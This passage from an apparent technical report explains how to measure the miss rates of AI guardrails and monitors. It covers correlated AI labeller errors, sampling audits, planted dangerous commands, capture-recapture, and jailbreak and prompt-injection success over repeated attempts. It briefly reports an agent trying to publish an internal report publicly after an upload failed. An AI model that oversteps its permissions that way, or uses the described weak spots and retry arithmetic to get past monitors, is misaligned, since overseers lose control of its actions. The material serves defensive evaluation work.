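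When a labeller marks a real violation as harmless, that violation drops out of the miss rate's denominator. This makes the measured rate too low if the labeller tends to overlook the same violations as the guardrail. Suppose a guardrail misses 20 of 100 violations and the labeller overlooks 10 of the 100. If the guardrail missed 2 of those 10 and caught the other 8, the measured rate is 18 out of 90, still 20%. If the guardrail missed all 10, the measured rate is 10 out of 90, or about 11%.

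A larger test doesn't fix this. With 10,000 violations and the same shared errors, the measured miss rate is still 11%, and its interval of 10.5% to 11.8% is far below the true rate of 20%.

### AI labellers may share the guardrail's blind spots

Labelling by hand is slow, so testers often have language models do it, either alone or as a panel that votes. Many guardrails are language models too. If a developer labelled the test set with the guardrail's own model and instructions, the developer would find hardly any misses, however many there were. A different model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the guardrail's.

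Several studies have found that AI judges' errors overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge tended to err on the same items. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

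The evidence conflicts on whether a labeller from another company is much safer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

Two models can catch more together than either does alone. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners, which are language models instructed to look for a particular flaw in the record of an agent's test run. When the flaw was an unclear specification of the answer's format, GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the flawed transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 45%, and the two together caught 61%, about what we would expect if their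 misses were independent. When the flaw was that answers had been left where the agent could find them, GPT-5.4 caught 70%, Claude caught 42%, and the two together caught 75%, less than the roughly 83% expected from independent misses. The format figures come from only 20 flawed transcripts, so the apparent independence could be due to chance.

Human labels can also be wrong. The reviewers who checked the final test could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their labels towards it. Mohl and colleagues caution that long transcripts are hard to grade and that their reviewers may have overlooked flaws. Hiding the guardrail's decision from reviewers prevents the bias towards its output, but they may still overlook the same subtle violations.

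### Incidents that somebody noticed are the easier ones

An interval is also valid only if the test violations are a random sample of all the violations of interest. Testers often collect them from incidents that somebody noticed, and people tend to notice the obvious ones. In the following invented example, a guardrail misses 5% of obvious violations and 60% of subtle ones, while people notice half of the obvious violations and 5% of the subtle ones.

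| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the guardrail | 40 | 120 | 160 (16%) |
| Noticed, so in the test set | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Missed in the test set | 20 | 6 | 26 (6.3%) |

Subtle violations make up a fifth of all violations but only 2% of the test set, so the test gives a miss rate of 6.3% when the true rate is 16%. The test's interval of 4% to 9% excludes the true rate because it doesn't account for this difference in mix. An interval calculated from Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions has the same limitation.

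The way test cases are selected can also make a guardrail look worse than it is. If people notice violations mainly because of the damage they cause, a collection of incidents will consist largely of violations that the guardrail in use at the time let through. A new guardrail that misses the same kinds of violations will then have a high miss rate on that collection, even if it catches nearly all others.

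*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers also check a sample of unflagged items when a scanner reports only what it flags. If the behaviour is rare, it suggests running a broader scanner first and labelling the flagged items by hand. This helps reviewers find more cases, but the test set still excludes any that the broader scanner misses. Random sampling of live traffic avoids this problem but requires far more reviewing.

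Testers can also manufacture violations, but these can be too easy to detect. Mohl and colleagues used manufactured violations while developing their scanners, because natural examples were scarce, but left them out of the final measurements. When they gave agents access to the correct answer, the agents often ignored it and did the task honestly, so the transcripts contained little to detect. When they instructed agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners flagged nearly every case, but this behaviour was much less realistic.

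### A hundred confirmed violations may take a thousand reviews

Before testing their scanners, Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts they would need. Estimating a scanner's sensitivity, or catch rate, was the most demanding part because its precision depended on the number of confirmed flawed transcripts. They recommended about 100 flawed transcripts, which they said would give a margin of ±8.5 points for a scanner that catches 85%. The Wilson interval for 15 misses in 100 is slightly narrower, from 9% to 23%. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, finding 100 means screening about 1,000 by hand. If only one action in a thousand is a violation, as in the example of a million actions, finding 100 would mean screening about 100,000.

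They also calculated that a perfect grader needs 59 clean transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, in line with the rule of three. A grader who catches half of the flaws needs about 120, because each transcript is half as likely to expose a flaw.

To find more flawed transcripts per hour of reviewing, the team aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This over-represented flagged transcripts, so the team weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. For leaked answers, GPT-5.4 had caught 52 of the 62 transcripts that reviewers confirmed as flawed, an unweighted miss rate of 16%. Weighting raised this to 30% because the missed transcripts tended to represent more unreviewed ones.

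Even with this design, the team struggled to reach 100 confirmed cases. They had 62 confirmed cases of leaked answers, which gave a 95% interval of 16% to 42% for GPT-5.4's miss rate. They had only 10 confirmed cases of broken tools, and the interval ran from 0% to 58%.

### Comparing guardrails at the same false-positive rate

Two miss rates can be compared fairly only if both guardrails wrongly block the same share of permitted items on the same data, which is why Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to the same refusal rate. In the test for leaked answers, GPT-5.4 missed 30% of the flawed transcripts and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound ones, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 58% and wrongly flagged 5%. GPT-5.4 may be better at finding leaks, or it may just flag transcripts more readily. On the transcripts that Mohl and colleagues used for development, the scanners' false-positive rates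 were much closer (7% and 5%), and so were their misses (15 and 17 out of 32).

Testers should compare guardrails at a false-positive rate that an operator would accept in use, because a guardrail that misses less than another at a rate of 5% can miss more at 0.5%. They also need many harmless items to match the rates precisely. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 5 of 1,000 harmless items, its measured false-positive rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, so two guardrails with the same measured rate may have different true rates. If one guardrail has both fewer misses and fewer wrongful blocks on the same data, it performed better and testers don't need to match the rates, though the difference could still be due to chance.

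A difference between two guardrails' measured miss rates may be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and allowed for repeated runs, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs with 95% confidence. Testing both guardrails on the same violations makes it easier to detect a real difference. Suppose guardrail A misses 20 of 200 violations and guardrail B misses 30. Their separate 95% confidence intervals, 7% to 15% and 11% to 21%, overlap. If B missed everything that A missed and ten more, then A caught all ten violations on which they differed. If the guardrails were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 500 tests. If they instead missed entirely different violations, they differed on 50, and a split of 30 to 20 or wider would happen by chance about one time in five. Testers need to publish the result for each violation, because the totals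 of 20 and 30 are the same in both cases.

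## How can misses be counted in live traffic?

A test set contains only violations that somebody has already found or invented. To learn how many violations a guardrail misses in live traffic, an operator has to check the items it passed, where violations are rare and unlabeled. The operator can review a sample of those items, plant known violations, or compare what two different detectors catch. Reviewing flagged items or collecting user complaints takes less work but doesn't give a miss rate.

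### Auditing a sample of what passed

Suppose an agent attempts a million actions and its guardrail blocks 5,000 of them. Reviewers check the blocked actions and confirm that 800 were violations. If 160 of the 995,000 actions that passed were also violations, the guardrail missed 160 of 960 violations, a miss rate of 17%. But the reviewers don't know how many of the passed actions were violations, so they have to estimate it.

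A plain random sample works badly here. Reviewers who checked 2,000 of the passed actions would find no violations about 72% of the time and report a miss rate of 0%. If they found one, they would count it as 498 misses (995,000 ÷ 2,000) and report a miss rate of 38%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains more generally that random sampling estimates the share of defects correctly on average, but individual estimates vary widely when defects are rare.

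The estimated miss rate can be wrong even on average, because the estimated number of misses also appears in its denominator. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this in searches for relevant documents, such as those lawyers run before a trial. In one of his examples, a search had found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. Estimates based on samples of 100 documents the search had returned and 100 it had not averaged 31%. Webber also noted that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to review fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a relevant document the search missed and so can make the search look better.

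Reviewers can do better by concentrating on the actions most likely to be misses. Many violations that get through score just below the guardrail's blocking threshold. With stratified sampling, reviewers could split the passed actions into the 20,000 with the highest scores and the other 975,000, then check 1,000 from each group.

| Passed actions | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
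|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 highest-scored | 1,000 | 8 | 160 | about 310 |
| Other 975,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 2,925 |

A high-scored action had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so each violation found in that group stands for 20. An action in the other group had a 1 in 975 chance, so each violation found there would stand for 975. This is called weighting by inverse sampling probability. Without it, the 8 violations found in the 2,000 reviewed actions would have led to an estimate of about 3,980 misses among the 995,000. Ignoring the weights can also make a detector look better than it is, as it would have for GPT-5.4 in the test by Mohl and colleagues.

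The estimate is therefore 160 misses and a miss rate of 17%, but the data are also consistent with a much higher rate. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 1,000 actions is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3%, and 0.3% of 975,000 is 2,925. Adding the 160 gives 3,085 misses and a miss rate of 79%. The uncertainty about the high-scored group matters much less. If the other 975,000 actions included no misses, the miss rate would be between 9% and 28%.

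To set an upper limit of 100 on the estimated misses in the larger group, the reviewers would have to check about 29,000 of its actions and find no violations. With 160 misses in the high-scored group, the miss rate would then be at most about 25%. At one minute per action, the checking would take about 480 hours.

An auditor can also start from the miss rate to be ruled out. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on natural-language searches of databases, does this for recall. If a guardrail has caught G violations and its miss rate is to be no higher than m, it can have at most

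A = G × m ÷ (1 − m)

misses. For a pool of M passed items, the number that reviewers must check without finding a violation is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − A/M)

for 95% confidence. With 800 violations caught and a limit of 10%, A is 88, and reviewers who sample all 995,000 passed actions at random need to check about 34,000. Even a guardrail well within the limit would often fail this test. If its true miss rate were 5%, there would be about 42 misses, and the chance of finding none of them in 34,000 actions would be only about one in four. The auditor would then need a larger sample.

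The audit also has to include items that the guardrail never examined. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. An audit of the 713 approved actions would measure the reviewer's own misses. To estimate the end-to-end miss rate, auditors would also have to sample the 9,280 unreviewed actions.

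### Score-weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing items into two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes a system that has run daily for over a year. In typical configurations it samples between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

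weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small constant that ensures the lowest-scored items can still be sampled. Items without a score get a substitute score, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

Suppose two items each have 1,000 views, and one scores 0.9 while the other scores 0.01. The first is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample. If both do and both are violations, the second therefore counts about 90 times as much in the estimate. The full formula for prevalence is

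θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (Cᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing item i, and Cᵢ and Yᵢ are again its views and its label (1 for a violation). An operator who wants a miss rate can use the same sampling method on passed items but count items rather than views:

estimated misses = (1/m) × Σ (Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where m is the number of draws. Dividing this by itself plus the number of confirmed catches gives the miss rate.

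The scores make each label more informative. In three policy areas, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when it sampled by views alone. The scores determine only which items get a label, so poor scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Pinterest simulated badly degraded scores, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence.

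Sampling high-scored items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, Pinterest raised the scores to the fourth power. Violations then made up 20% of the sample, compared with 1.9% with the ordinary scores, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide because a few low-scored items had such large weights that they dominated the result.

The same difficulty arises when the scoring model misses the same kinds of violations as the guardrail. Those violations get low scores, so few of them enter the sample. On most days reviewers would find none of them and the estimate would be too low, but occasionally they would find one and the estimate would jump. The average over many days would be right, but a single audit could easily miss the problem. An auditor can reduce this risk by using scores from a different kind of model or by reserving part of the budget for a plain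 random sample.

### False alarms can outnumber the misses

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which costs about a twentieth as much per label as human review and makes 29,000 labels affordable. But when violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can produce more false alarms than there are real misses.

If the labeller in the audit of 995,000 actions wrongly marked one harmless action in 1,000 as a violation, the reviewers would expect about one such error among the 1,000 low-scored actions. That one error would count as 975 misses and raise the estimated miss rate from 17% to 59%.

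Pinterest's formula for the effect on prevalence is

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence, r is the labeller's catch rate and f is its false-positive rate. If 0.1% of views go to violations, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. Had the labeller made no false alarms, its 10% of missed violations would have reduced the figure only to 0.09%. For this reason Pinterest writes its labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

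If r and f are known, the correction used in the SALUS audit gives the true prevalence: (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f). A small error in f can distort the result. If f is really 0.15% but Pinterest believes it is 0.1%, the corrected prevalence is 0.16% instead of 0.1%. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 harmless items with reliable labels. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the gap between model and human labels is large enough to look like a real change.

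Pinterest estimates r and f from a random part of the daily sample, which people also label. A set of old examples could give the wrong error rates, because the AI labeller may make more mistakes on widely viewed or high-risk content. Error rates also differ between models. On one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single professional reviewer did, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. A majority vote of three human reviewers found about 3 points more than one reviewer, so a single person's labels aren't a perfect standard.

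An auditor should therefore have people recheck every apparent miss, especially those with large weights. Rechecking removes false alarms but doesn't find violations the labeller overlooked. The auditor can estimate how many were overlooked by slipping known violations into the sample. If the labeller recognises 80% of them, the 8 violations found among the high-scored actions are probably 8 out of 10. That would raise the estimate from 160 misses to 200, and the miss rate from 17% to 20%.

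### Planting known violations

Planting violations can measure a guardrail's miss rate directly, because whoever plants them knows how many there are. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but most prompts are harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often users approve something dangerous. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment built for the study, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

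Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 and auto mode blocked 937. Subtracting the totals Anthropic published gives the full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%, while the testers' miss rate was 86%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's miss rate did not depend on when the command appeared.

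These rates apply only to the planted commands and the conditions of the study. The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because they had no code of their own to lose. Auto mode's miss rate could be much higher on subtler commands. When it missed real dangerous actions, it had usually misjudged whether the user had consented, and the planted commands hardly tested that judgement because they were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task.

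With 1,053 independent commands, the 95% interval for auto mode's miss rate would be 9% to 13%. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If it reused a few dozen, the interval should be considerably wider.

In OpenAI's tests of Codex, the measured miss rate depended heavily on which violations were planted. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because the company's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The automatic reviewer missed 0.7% of the actions caused by malicious instructions when the test covered running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It missed 9.8% when the test also included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Some of the difference therefore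 comes from cases that may not be violations.

A planted test can run on a live system, as long as the planted action can't take effect. The tester could submit the action to the guardrail and discard it whatever the guardrail decides. This would test the deployed version with its current settings, including any fixed rules that let actions skip the classifier. But planted violations can cover only the types that the tester thought of. A random audit can find unexpected types, though it needs far more labels.

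### Estimating misses from the overlap between two detectors

If two detectors examine the same traffic, the overlap between their catches provides information about what both missed. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch has marks. If 80% do, the first catch probably contained about 80% of all the fish. C. G. Johannes Petersen used the method on plaice in a Danish fjord in the 1890s. It is known as capture-recapture, and its basic formula is

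N̂ = n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector caught, n₁₂ is the number that both caught, and N̂ is the estimated total. The estimated miss rate of the first detector is then 1 − n₁ ÷ N̂, which simplifies to 1 − n₁₂ ÷ n₂. In other words, the second detector's catches serve as a test set for the first.

The method is appealing for guardrails because nobody has to review the items that neither detector flagged. Someone still has to confirm the catches, since false alarms would distort all three counts. The formula also assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that whether one catches a violation doesn't affect the chance that the other does.

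Anthropic's study makes it possible to test the formula, because the true number of violations is known. Treating the testers as one detector and auto mode as the other gives

143 × 937 ÷ 137 = 978

where the true number was 1,053. The total is only 7% too low, but the estimated miss rate of auto mode is 1 − 137 ÷ 143, or 4%, when the true rate was 11%. The formula implies that both detectors missed 35 commands, and they really missed 110.

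The error arises because the commands that testers noticed were also easier for auto mode to catch. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers blocked, but only 88% of those they approved. The capture-recapture estimate applies the 96% to all the commands. The correlation between the testers' and auto mode's decisions was only about 0.09, but it made the estimated miss rate less than half the true one. The better a detector is, the fewer commands it misses, so a modest error in the estimated total becomes a large error in the miss rate.

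Confidence intervals don't reveal the problem. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how completely two sources recorded cases of the disease, uses a version of the formula by Chapman that reduces bias in small samples:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (n₁₂ + 1) − 1

For Anthropic's counts, this also gives an estimate of 978, with a 95% interval of 947 to 1,008. The true total of 1,053 is well above that range because the interval accounts for chance but not for dependence between the detectors.

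Detectors of different kinds have less correlated misses. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined two detectors of AI-written text. One, Open Pangram, was a classifier trained on labelled examples, and the other measured how predictable the text was to language models. Their misses still had correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 on two sets of texts written wholly or partly by AI, and the team warned that this would make its estimates of AI-written text too low.

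A third detector, Pangram 4, came from the same developer as Open Pangram, and its misses overlapped with Open Pangram's much more. On one set of AI-written texts, Pangram 4 missed 4% of those that Open Pangram caught and 36% of those that Open Pangram missed. Because Open Pangram caught 72% of the texts, Pangram 4's overall miss rate was about 13%. Capture-recapture with these two detectors would have estimated it at 4%. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate for this reason. An operator who checks a guardrail with another model from the same company could underestimate its miss rate in the same way.

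The method can work well when the two sources miss cases for different reasons. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) applied it to deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. The inspectorate had missed deaths in road traffic and the military, while the mortality register relied on a doctor marking the death certificate as a work accident. Combining four registers also gave a count of 246. The match is encouraging, but that count leaves out any death that all four registers missed, so the true number may have been higher.

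Two sources aren't enough to check whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease statistics, recommends at least three, but found only one study that had used three databases. The review reports that dependence is strongly suspected in such data because the doctors who code a case in hospital records are often responsible for reporting it elsewhere too. A third source helps to model this dependence, but it can't reveal violations that are hard for every detector to catch. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used an estimator that gives a lower bound on the total, because mild cases of whooping cough were expected to be less likely to reach any source.

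For guardrails, too, the result is usually best read as a minimum, but the estimate is too high when the detectors tend to catch different things. For example, users can't report a post that a filter removed before anyone saw it, so the filter's catches and the users' reports barely overlap. If they don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. Both detectors therefore need to examine the same items, with neither acting until the other has decided.

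### Why reviewing flagged items can't give a miss rate

Many operators review only items that another check has flagged. This gives the share of flagged items that are harmful but no information about the rest. For example, Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These rates don't cover unflagged sessions, and the flagged sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data.

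The following invented example shows how these percentages could arise even if auto mode prevented no more harm than manual approval. Each mode has the same total number of sessions.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions that were flagged | 63 | 24 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

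This could happen if the flagging system relied on a model with the same blind spots as auto mode's classifier. It would easily catch harmful actions that inattentive people approved but would tend to miss those the classifier allowed. If the system instead flagged a larger share of the harmful sessions in auto mode, the percentages would understate auto mode's real advantage.

The number of harmless sessions flagged also affects the result. If the system flagged 1,000 sessions under manual approval and 2,625 under auto mode, and 63 in each mode were harmful, the percentages would again be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also had to choose auto mode at the time, so those who did may have given the agent different work from those who approved each step.

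The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so the result is less likely to depend on one cut-off. The gap is reasonable evidence that flagged auto mode sessions contained less serious harm than flagged manual ones. Extending that conclusion to all sessions would require a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode. If reviewers found no harm in 3,000 of them, they could estimate that at most about 0.1% of unflagged sessions were harmful. Among 99,000 unflagged sessions, there could still be about 99 harmful ones, about four times the 24 flagged in the example. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of harmful actions that users or auto mode stopped.

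### User reports and incident logs give a minimum

A confirmed report of harm that got through proves at least one miss. If a guardrail caught 800 violations in a month and users reported 12 others that reviewers confirmed, the miss rate was at least 12 ÷ 812, or about 1.5%. In the audit example, where the estimate was 17%, this minimum would be true but of little use. The minimum could be wrong unless the 12 are separate violations from the same period and of the same types as the 800.

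The gap between the minimum and the true rate depends on whether people notice violations and have a reason to report them. Pinterest points out that some users don't report violating content because they were looking for it, and that rare types of violation produce too few reports to track. Users of an AI agent are likely to notice if it deletes a database, but they may never learn that it leaked a password to a public website.

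Logs of prevented incidents record only catches, so they can't be used to estimate even a minimum number of misses. For example, Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed.

Reports can be incomplete even when the harm is obvious and the law requires someone to report it. Norwegian employers must notify the labour inspectorate when an employee dies in an accident at work. Gjertsen and colleagues found that the inspectorate's register contained 171 of the 246 deaths they identified, so at least 30% were missing.

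## What happens to the miss rate when someone keeps trying to get through?

An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't trying to evade the guardrail, so its mistakes are a mixture of cases that are easy and hard to catch. The average miss rate over typical cases is a fair prediction of how many of them will get through. The average is a poor guide when someone is trying to get past the guardrail, because they will look for the cases it handles worst.

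Suppose violations come in ten equally common kinds, and a guardrail misses 1% of the violations in each of nine kinds and 60% in the tenth. Its average-case miss rate is 6.9%, but an attacker who has discovered the tenth kind gets through 60% of the time. The worst-case miss rate is the rate on the cases the guardrail handles worst, so it depends on how finely the tester divides them. It is 60% when measured by kind, but if one particular request of the tenth kind gets through every time, it is 100% when measured by request.

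For many systems, the worst-case miss rate is probably close to 100%. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, said it had found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a way past the safeguards that works across many harmful requests. If every product has a worst-case rate near 100%, the rate can't help anyone choose between them. It is more useful to know how many attempts or how much work an attacker needs.

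### At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts succeed 64% of the time

If each attempt gets through with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a miss rate of 5%, all 20 attempts fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time.

| Miss rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
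|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

An operator would need a miss rate of about 0.26% per attempt to keep the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts to 5%.

Published attack success rates often count a request as a success if any of several attempts at it works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance over 90 attempts, although the attack itself is no better. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

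The measured rate also depends on how the results are averaged. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes the success rate over all attempts from the average of the rates for each case. If one case succeeds on its only attempt and another fails on all 99 of its attempts, the rate over all attempts is 1% and the average across cases is 50%.

### Real attempts aren't independent

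Several tests of Anthropic's Claude models recorded how often malicious instructions in material the model read took effect, both on a single attempt and within a larger number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives those for Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026) gives the figures for the two later models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The values in the fourth column are calculated with the formula.

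| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

These attack success rates partly reflect the model's own resistance, and the tests differed too much to rank the models. But in every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts.

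The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests get through 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 5% per attempt, but after 20 attempts only 44% of requests have succeeded, and the figure can never pass 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. After many attempts at one request, the chance that all N have failed is then roughly proportional to

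N^(−α)

where α is one of the curve's two parameters. This falls much more slowly than (1 − p)ᴺ. For Opus 4.5, going from 10 attempts to 100 reduced the share of attacks that had failed every time from 66% to 37%. With independent attempts it would have dropped from 62% to under 1%.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure, because that person has a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first. *Cortex* therefore treats an adaptive attacker's whole series of attempts as one trial with a fixed budget. If ten testers each make 20 attempts and four of them eventually succeed, the useful result is 4 out of 10 testers, with a 95% interval of 17% to 69%. Reporting 4 successes in 200 attempts, or 2%, would make the guardrail look much stronger and the measurement much more precise.

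Attackers also learn from each other. Once someone publishes a working method, thousands of people can succeed on their first attempt, including people who could never have found it themselves.

### Bans and account limits

The formula puts no limit on the number of attempts, but an operator can close an account after a few blocked requests. If the limit is three and the miss rate is 5% per attempt, an attacker has a 14% chance of getting through before losing the account. With seven accounts, and so 21 attempts, the chance rises to 66%. The value of the ban depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account. Six more accounts might take half an hour if an email address is enough, but they take 12 days if the operator checks identity documents and each new account takes two days to obtain.

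Bans also make false positives more harmful. A user who sends 1,000 permitted requests a month to a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.5% can expect five wrong blocks. If wrong blocks are independent, the chance of at least three in the month is 88%. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it is about 1.4%. An operator therefore needs a very low false-positive rate to set a strict limit without banning many legitimate users. Even then, someone whose legitimate work resembles a violation could quickly lose their account.

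Closing accounts does little against malicious instructions in a web page or file, because the account belongs to the victim. It also doesn't make sense for accidents, but agents can repeat those too, since a blocked agent may try another route to the same goal without any malice. Auto mode limits these retries by returning the decision to the user after three blocks in a row. At its 17% miss rate on real dangerous actions, and with independent retries, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time, compared with 98% for twenty attempts. The user may not reliably stop the action, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, but people might pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks.

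### Measuring effort instead of a rate

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for each, and the jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a worst-case miss rate would have shown no difference between the systems. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours of expert work and a new method, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

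The comparison covers only requests related to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found the same system much easier to get past on other subjects, and some recent systems could be bypassed with basic, widely available methods. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

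Evaluators can measure effort in hours, attempts or money, but each measure has weaknesses. The hours needed depend on the tester's skill. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that some attempts take far more resources than others, because some attackers use additional models or heavy computation to prepare each one. Money covers both labour and computing, but the price of a method can fall sharply once somebody publishes it.

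Time to the first success is also an incomplete measure. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 requests, and getting the first takes five hours on either of two guardrails. On one, the same method then works for the other 19 requests, so the attacker finishes in about five hours. On the other, each new request takes another five hours, for a total of 100. Plotting requests answered against time would show this difference.

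If nobody gets through, the result sets an upper limit on the success rate, much as a test with no misses sets one on the miss rate. Suppose ten testers spend 40 hours each without getting through. If the chance of success were the same every hour, the rule of three would put it below 3 in 400, so the average time to a success would be at least 133 hours. But testers who learn as they go become more likely to succeed, so their chance in later hours may be higher than the first 400 hours suggest.

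All these measures depend on how hard the testers tried. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% with better-prepared tests.

### From measured effort to a decision about deployment

Seven hours of expert work may be ample protection against one kind of misuse and far too little against another. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers, starting with what the protection is for:

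1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that stop harmful use, those that keep attackers from getting access and those that maintain the other two over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, such as attack exercises and tests on existing data, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
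4. Plan regular reassessment, because new ways past the safeguards will appear.
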